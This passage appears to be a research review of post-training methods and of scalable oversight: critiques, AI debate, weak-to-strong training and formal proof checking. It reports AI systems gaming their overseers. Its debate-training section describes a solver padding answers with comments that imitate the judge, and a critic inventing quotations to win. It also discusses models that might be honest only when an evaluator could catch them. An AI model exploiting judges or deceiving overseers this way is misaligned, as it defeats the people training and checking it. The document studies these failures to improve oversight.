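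Being short was therefore not enough for success. The result is weaker evidence that poor checkability was the obstacle, because SFT had already used the same ranking to select its examples, leaving DPO little new information to add.

Having many human ratings doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected over 250 million ratings of captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. They still found limits to both RLHF and DPO, and the best models of the time wrote captions that were less funny than those of the top human contestants.

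*Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) instead rewards replies in a conversation according to the probability of laughter predicted by a model of the audience. Training also needed penalties for repetition and straying from the topic. A fluency score could detect shuffled words, but a later reward that combined several checks also rejected some witty replies. The policy still improved on the study's own score, with 110 of 1,000 conversations scoring zero, down from 184. Joke-writing can therefore be trained to some extent, though a higher score doesn't show that people would laugh.

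Factual recall is the hardest case to explain with the four properties. When an answer key supplies the labels, all four predict a gain, yet fine-tuning fails. Zhao and colleagues' argument about the size of differences doesn't explain the failure either, because when answers are either right or wrong, the strategy with more right answers also wins more comparisons.

### Why factual recall improves so little

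In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first. They removed any test question about a fact in the training set. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
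| SFT on given answers | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

DPO added about one point on the first three benchmarks, while reinforcement learning added ten. Factual recall is therefore trainable, and much of the apparent difference between it and other tasks comes from the choice of algorithm.

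In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which part of reinforcement learning matters. They trained a model on facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts it had previously failed to recall. Reinforcement learning recovered 10.1% of these facts when it used fresh answers from the current model, and 3.4% when it reused answers from the start of training. SFT on the given answers recovered 1.0%.

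Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers recovered 9.6%, so learning from wrong answers seemed to add little. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as repeated SFT. The two teams agree that fresh answers help, but disagree on how much learning from wrong answers adds.

The type of check also mattered. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised scores by 13 to 16 points when a language model judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer, but by only 1 to 4 points when a program required an exact match. The reward can therefore be poor even when answers are short and easy to check.

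Recall may also take more steps than it seems. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models do 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when the prompt makes them skip their reasoning. For example, a model can identify a medical procedure from its code by first recalling the chapter and then the range that contains the code.

None of the methods helped on SimpleQA, where the models started out about 4% correct. This suggests a fifth possible predictor of success, how often the model can already produce a good answer. On Natural Questions, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers per question before training. Among the questions the model initially got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed about 84% of those where at least 65 of the 128 answers were correct, about 52% of those where 9 to 16 were correct, and 6% to 13% of those where none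 were.

The hard questions were nevertheless the most useful for training. Questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone gave 83% of the full gain. Some of those answers appeared during training, and the reward made them more likely.

### What the model can already do

The closed-form optimum shows why prior ability should matter, because preference training reweights answers that the reference model already gives. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the exact effect for SFT on preferred answers, the simplest way to learn from comparisons. Suppose a share p of the model's answers are good, and evaluators always prefer a good answer to a bad one but otherwise choose at random. Their formula then gives the trained model's win rate against the original as

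$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

This is 62.5% when half the answers are good, but only 50.5% when 1% are. A model whose answers are nearly all good has little to gain either. Repeated training can improve a model more, but it also needs some good answers to start from.

Some researchers conclude that post-training only brings out existing abilities. Zhao and colleagues build this assumption into their theorem. They cite work in which reinforcement learning on a single example was effective, and work that found reasoning behaviors in models before any post-training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews studies in which a base model, given many attempts, solved most of what the trained model could. The factual recall results fit this view too, since the gap between the models before and after training mostly closed at 256 attempts.

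Other studies in Qu's review show that training can do more than make a model more consistent. In one, reinforcement learning taught models to apply two functions in sequence after they had learned each one separately. In another, reinforcement learning early in pretraining increased the number of problems a model could solve even when allowed many attempts at each. The DPO version of Olmo 3 Think also solved more AIME problems than the SFT version in up to 32 attempts, which is hard to explain by greater consistency alone.

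Qu's own experiments show how both results can occur. Three small models learned to rotate a five-digit string and to change its first digit. They performed each operation almost perfectly but solved no test problems that combined the two. Reinforcement learning then failed completely for two models. The third improved from 0% to 48% because, according to its logs, it had occasionally solved training problems before reinforcement learning began (6 of 2,000).

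Just 100 worked examples of combined operations made a large difference to Qwen3-1.7B, one of the failing models. After them, it solved 6% of the test problems on a single attempt and 18% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised these rates to 45% and 48%. The model became more reliable and also solved problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. An occasional complete success was a good predictor of whether reinforcement learning would help, unlike skill at the separate steps.

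*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that increases the reliability of behavior a model can already reach in practice, and creation as training that extends what it can reach. Whether training counts as one or the other therefore depends on the number of attempts. A solution that appears once in a million samples is practically out of reach for someone who draws 64.

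Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure reachability by the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{length}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where P is a program that may use the model and contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But pretrained models typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Much of the ability came from pretraining, yet making it easy to use took a substantial amount of further information.

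Nearly all of this evidence concerns SFT or reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. Nobody has shown how well prior ability predicts the gain from training on human comparisons across many tasks. Prior ability also overlaps with the other properties, since a model that often makes mistakes will rarely complete a task with a hundred dependent steps.

### Several clinical tasks in one study

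Training the same models on several tasks removes some of these differences. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, applying SFT, then DPO, and testing the models after each stage. The first three rows give F₁ scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are true.

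| Task | Preferred over rejected answer | Llama: start, SFT, DPO | Mistral: start, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a urinary infection | Physician's diagnosis over the other option | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Choosing who replies to a patient | Physician's choice over the other option | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent | Physician's choice over the other option | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
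| Open-ended exam questions | Correct answer over a random wrong one | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarizing discharge notes (1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary over Llama 2's | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |

Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for simple classification and that DPO helps with more complex tasks. They suggest, but did not test, that SFT teaches associations between words, while the rejected answers in DPO help a model learn subtler patterns.

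The first two tasks are nearly identical on the four properties. In both, a physician can judge the answer, the answer can be checked against a label, only one answer is right, and reaching it takes few steps. Yet DPO added 14 to 16 points on one task and nothing on the other, recognizing infections. The simplest explanation is that SFT had left almost no room for improvement on that task.

The urgency results show how much the starting model can matter. With the same messages and physician's labels, DPO improved Llama by 12 points but did not help Mistral.

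In the first four tasks, the pairs ranked a known correct answer above a wrong one, and nobody compared two answers written by a model. The exam results therefore show that a model can learn clinical reasoning from an answer key through DPO, but not that it would learn it as well from physicians' preferences.

The number of steps in a task also doesn't by itself explain the results of a broader comparison. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma et al., 2024) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks. These methods helped little with complex reasoning but improved performance in mathematics, which also takes several steps.

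### What else changes with the task

The source of the labels can matter as much as the task. In the 14-dataset experiment by Ivison and colleagues, switching datasets changed the truthfulness score by up to 14.6 points. The gains from the best dataset varied slightly less than that across the six groups of benchmarks. If a study takes its chat labels from volunteers and its mathematics labels from an answer key, the difference between its chat and mathematics results could come from the labels.

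A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mix of data, its score on a standard test of reward models rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6.

Results also depend on the training algorithm. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible programs and one comparison, in which the first beats the second. Perfect SFT gives the first program all the probability. DPO can reach a perfect loss while giving 80% to the third, which was not part of the comparison. DPO's result can therefore be better or worse than SFT's, depending on how good the third program is. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adds that data selected for one method may not suit another, so giving every method the same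 data does not guarantee a fair comparison.

The same algorithm can give very different results. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLHF on HH-RLHF, using four strengths of the KL penalty. The trained model beat its starting version in 55% to 70% of comparisons. When they replaced the learned reward model with the judge that had supplied the labels, the win rate was only 42% to 55%, even though the judge was a perfect source of labels, apparently because the optimization was less successful. The drop in training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

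That judge also scored the final models. GPT-4 likewise both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results in the clinical summarization task, so the DPO model may have learned to write better summaries or just to write like GPT-4. Ajayi and Mitra, by contrast, added a second judge, which ranked 15 models in nearly the same order. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 200 answers. Agreement was 89% before reinforcement learning and 95% after it, and the judge accepted no answers that the annotators rejected, so the model had probably not just learned to fool the judge.

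### How many tasks a test would need

A statistical test would use each task as one data point and check whether a property predicts the gain when the other three properties and prior ability are held constant. With twelve tasks, only a partial correlation above about 0.71 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss smaller effects.

Suppose one property explains a quarter of the variation that the others leave unexplained, which is a large effect. A study needs about 33 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it if the properties are uncorrelated, and more if they are correlated.

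| Share of the property's variation that the other four predict | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 33 |
| 40% | About 50 |
| 80% | About 130 |

The middle row corresponds to a correlation of 0.63, the overlap in Spangher and colleagues' data. If the property explained only 9% of the remaining variation, a study would need about 90 tasks even with no overlap. These figures also assume that the tasks are independent, and two sets of school mathematics problems would count as little more than one task. Every task would need the same starting model, algorithm and source of labels, and a separate judge for the results.

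Changing one property within a task would take far fewer tasks. The experiment with two-word summaries was meant to do this but changed several properties at once. Researchers could instead have evaluators judge the same pairs of answers in either three minutes or an hour, then train one model on each set of labels. The task and the answers would be the same, so a difference between the two models would come from how well the evaluators judged.

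## Training on tasks that humans cannot judge

Giving evaluators an hour instead of three minutes helps only if an hour is enough to judge the answer, as it is for a question about a short story. A programmer with an hour may still miss a security flaw in unfamiliar code, but could confirm it quickly if someone pointed to the line. No amount of study would let an evaluator tell today whether a forecast for 2050 is right.

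Tasks that are too hard for an evaluator to judge fall into three groups: those people could judge with more time, those they could judge with help, and those they could not judge at all. The boundaries depend on the evaluators and their tools, and they shift as models improve, because better models write longer and more complicated answers.

A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this example and call a task "hard-to-supervise" only if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Judging what a body of research implies is often such a task. For example, most 19th-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity.

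### What the four properties predict

The table applies the four properties to plain RLHF, in which people compare answers without assistance.

| Property | Could judge with more time | Could judge with help | Could not judge at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator expertise | Approval rises more than quality, unless the developer pays for the extra time | Quality rises only where unaided evaluators are right more often than not | Little gain, or a loss if the errors follow a pattern |
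| Checkability | Slow checks on a sample reveal any failure | Evaluators can check some claims but not the whole answer | Failure stays hidden unless a program can check the answer |
| Number of good answers | Variety falls | Variety falls | Variety falls, and the best answer may disappear unnoticed |
| Reasoning horizon | Each label takes longer | Evaluators miss the step that went wrong | A comparison reveals almost nothing about any step |

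The first column has the most evidence, including Wen and colleagues' experiment with hurried evaluators and the later rerun with the full story. Most experiments in the second column measure whether help makes evaluators more accurate, and few then train a model with the improved labels.

The third column is an extrapolation, because measuring whether training improved true quality requires knowing which answers are right, and nobody knows that for these tasks. Researchers simulate such tasks by hiding information from the judge, using a weak model as the judge, or withholding the answer key until the end. These simulations can show that a method fails, but success in them is weaker evidence, because the mistakes people make on questions beyond human knowledge may differ from those a weak judge makes on school mathematics.

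### Critiques that point to the error

A critique lets the evaluator confirm an error instead of having to find it. In one example from OpenAI, a program was supposed to open only files inside a particular folder, but its check also accepted other folders whose names began the same way. A reviewer who reads a critique pointing out this flaw can examine one line instead of the whole program.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticize summaries. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they also wrote better critiques. They still seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, and the team found no clear sign that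 this gap shrank as models grew.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to real programming requests and trained the critic itself, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques partly by whether they caught those bugs. The raters could therefore check each critique against a known error. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

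CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones produced critiques about as thorough as the model's, with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted labels, because running the whole process with and without critiques would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic's consistent biases could enter the labels and make training worse.

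Finding more flaws doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was 11 percentage points more accurate than the fact-checker's, so the team tested which kinds of assistance would help people judge those sentences.

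The best display showed raters search results and quotations from web pages, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the fact-checker handled the cases it was confident about and people shown quotations handled the rest.

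After more practice, the accuracy of unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the fact-checker's complete output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. A developer who tests an aid once and then uses it for a year could therefore get worse labels than unaided raters would have given.

### When help lowers accuracy

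People who consult a model can also be less accurate than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time before talking to a language model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

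In a second study, participants researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra time does not improve people's judgment if they spend it looking for reasons to agree with the model.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original gain may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

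*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People who saw a model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the model alone and 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. LSAT questions generally contain the information needed to answer them, so readers can check an explanation against the text. Someone judging an answer about contract law without knowing the subject can't check it this way.

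*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to identify the legal provision that applied to a piece of online content. Wrong AI suggestions lowered their accuracy, and those that were almost right lowered it most.

A critic also has to know something that the evaluator or the student doesn't. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained agents on written critiques of their actions. Hiding the reference solution and the evaluation criteria from the critic reduced the agents' success by 7.5% on average. Shortening the critic's detailed instructions had a much smaller effect. A task that nobody knows how to do has no reference solution to give the critic.

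### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge receives criticism of both answers. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The first debates about written texts, in 2022, did not make human judges more accurate. Debate later worked better when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. Some of these gains may therefore have come from the evidence that debaters found for the judge rather than from their arguments.

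People have since benefited from debates without hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. They selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The table compares the participants with several language models that judged the same kind of debate.

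| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The models in the table also started with far more right answers than the people, so they had less room to improve. People who heard a single model argue for one answer, and could question the model, showed no real change in accuracy (51.3% to 48.8%). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while one-sided advice left it at about 60%.

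Labels that are 57.6% accurate are still poor for training, since guessing gives 50%. If the remaining errors were random, training would need about 43 times as many comparisons as with perfect labels, according to Im and Li's rule for answers that a model separates poorly. With the weighted vote, which is 65.3% accurate, it would need about 11 times as many. Errors that come from a shared prior belief are not random, and more labels would only reinforce them. Keeping only the confident judgements could help. In the data that Carro and colleagues pooled, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

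Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved judgement in three of five model pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges often reported its opinion without checking it.

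Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. The evidence for the two conditions comes from only five pairings, so they are a plausible hypothesis, but a developer can test both before paying for any training.

### Training with debate

Better verdicts matter most if they remain accurate when a model is trained on them. The best experiment on this so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. The policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A smaller model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts were favourable, for example, the solver received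 a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Only a separate comparison run used the answer key in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems, so a weaker judge trained a stronger solver even without critiques. But without critiques, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that imitated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With critiques, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. That stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

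The critic had a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. When the team weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised accuracy while exploitation of the judge got worse.

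In this setting, asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster exploitation than scoring one solution at a time, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. In fiction, comparing pairs had worked much better than scoring stories separately. Comparison seems more useful when quality is a matter of degree than when an answer is either right or wrong, though one experiment of each kind is weak evidence.

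A true argument also has to persuade the judge. When the team rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved very slowly, although it learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge. Evidence is mixed on whether truth has an advantage in argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue most persuasively for what they believe. But when Carro and colleagues had several copies of one model discuss a debate, members of a minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). In panels made up of different models, minority members gave up wrong answers more often.

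*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight protocols like debate in production.

Critiques and debate both divide a judgement into smaller claims, which helps only if checking those claims is enough to answer the original question. Suppose five studies each find a new AI system safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance is 1 in 10. An evaluator could check every sentence in the five studies and still not know which figure is closer to the truth. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining such evidence an unsolved problem.

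### From easy tasks to hard ones

Developers can also train a model on tasks that people judge well and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. CriticGPT is an early example of this transfer. It was trained on critiques of code, but McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers reached that conclusion only 6% of the time. The comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged.

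Skill at easy tasks doesn't always transfer to harder ones. Qu's small models could not combine two operations that they had mastered separately, though a hundred worked examples helped one of the models a great deal. If a hard task combines easy parts in a new way, a few good examples of the combination may therefore help more than further practice on the parts, but those examples are unavailable for a task that nobody can judge.

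When humans cannot judge a task, the developer has to predict whether training on tasks they can judge will transfer to it, without being able to measure the result. A model trained to give honest answers to questions with known answers might learn to be honest, or it might equally learn to be honest only when an evaluator could catch it. Both earn the same reward in training. Testing on intermediate tasks, which are hard for the model but can still be checked, reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

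### A strong student with a weak teacher

A weak supervisor can label the hard tasks themselves, though its labels are less accurate than those available for easy tasks. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a strong model on a weaker model's labels to test whether it could outperform the weaker model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance difference between them.

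The usual measure, which *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also uses, is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72%, and the same student would have scored 80% if trained on true labels, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. Recovering 0% means that the student only matched its teacher.

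A student can beat its teacher when it is unable or slow to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes several such theories. In one, the training data contains both easy and hard patterns, such as an obvious symptom and a subtle symptom of the same disease. A weak teacher can use the obvious symptom to label patients who have both, and a strong student can learn from those patients to recognize the subtle one.

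The improvement can be large under favourable conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks that differ only in width. For some targets, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold reduction in the teacher's error brings a hundredfold reduction in the student's. For other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent. The student may not need to be the stronger model. In the bottleneck account, both are the same kind of linear model, and the student sees too few labels to copy the teacher exactly.

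Human mistakes may be easier to copy than these theories assume. If a labeler regularly prefers confident answers, a strong student can quickly learn that simple rule. If the student learned the same misconceptions from human writing, its errors are also related to the labelers' errors, unlike the errors in Geng and colleagues' account of weak supervision. The performance gap recovered can be calculated only where true labels exist, which is a practical obstacle for tasks that humans cannot judge.

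Yang and colleagues' survey of training with less human supervision describes methods that use no teacher and instead base rewards on a model's own certainty or on agreement among its answers. Rewarding agreement makes the model more likely to give whichever answer it already gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

### When a program replaces the evaluator

Formal proof almost completely removes the need for an expert reader. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (*Understanding AI*, November 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and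 its mathematical library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed the result.

Lean can check proofs that no person could judge in a reasonable time, because every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program can apply them without insight into the subject of the proof, and a persuasive style or a famous author makes no difference. Such proofs are therefore an ideal source of reward, except that correct ones are hard to find.

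People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. A careless formal version might define zeta by its infinite series and consider only the region where the series converges. Zeta has no zeros there, so this version is easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof as readily as a proof of the real hypothesis.

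Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. An expert has to read the theorem, the definitions it depends on and any extra assumptions, and can ignore nearly all of the 17 million lines. Mathematicians have also agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means.

Software rarely has an agreed formal specification. A developer might specify that a sorting function must return a list in order, but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more dangerous, because a policy that finds one gets full reward for exploiting it. Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a request such as "recommend a fair housing policy", and most of the judgement lies in deciding what to specify.

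### Whether judging stays easier than producing

Critiques, debate and human checking of formal statements all rest on the assumption that judging some part of the work is easier than doing it. McAleese and colleagues assume that people can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug, which is easier to confirm than to find. If this holds at every level of skill, people can supervise models somewhat more capable than they are, those models can help supervise still more capable ones, and so on.

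The opposing view is that judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as both writers and judges. The correlation between a model's own accuracy and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. The strongest models were also the most likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. On mathematics problems that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, the Qwen model preferred its own answer 86% of the time.

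These correlations show that judging takes skill, not that it is as hard as producing. Good chess players recognize good moves better than weak players do, even though recognizing a good move can be easier than finding it. A judge whose skill stays fixed will therefore eventually fall behind a model that keeps improving. The results of Elasky and colleagues fit this reading. The critic's advantage over the judge predicted whether debate would help, but how much easier judging was than solving for the critic did not.

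Training on human approval can leave a model with mostly subtle errors, which reviewers often miss. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 40 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. A reviewer approves every correct answer and rejects 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, catching 38 of the 50 wrong answers, or 76%. If training then makes the model produce correct answers, obvious errors and subtle errors in the same proportions as the approved answers, two thirds of its remaining errors will be subtle, and the same reviewer will catch only 43% of them all. The model makes fewer mistakes than before, but the reviewer's approval is now much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

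A critic can make an answer easier to judge than to write again, if it finds subtle errors that the reviewer can confirm. This works less well when no single line is wrong. A business plan may fail because it never considered a competitor, and a safety study may fail because it tested the wrong behaviour. To notice what is missing, a judge needs a good idea of what a complete answer would contain, which is most of what they would need to write one.

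When an outcome lies years ahead, judging an answer becomes harder than producing one. Anyone can forecast a country's 2050 population in a few seconds, but judging the forecast properly means waiting. Scientists can cope with slow feedback because later experiments correct earlier mistakes, as they did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on keeping advanced AI under control cannot rely on this, since the first serious mistake might be deploying a dangerous system. A reward that arrives in 2050 also comes too late for a model being trained in 2026. Developers can train on forecasts whose outcomes are already known, but they then have to trust that skill at short or past forecasts carries over to long ones, which nobody will be able to test for decades.
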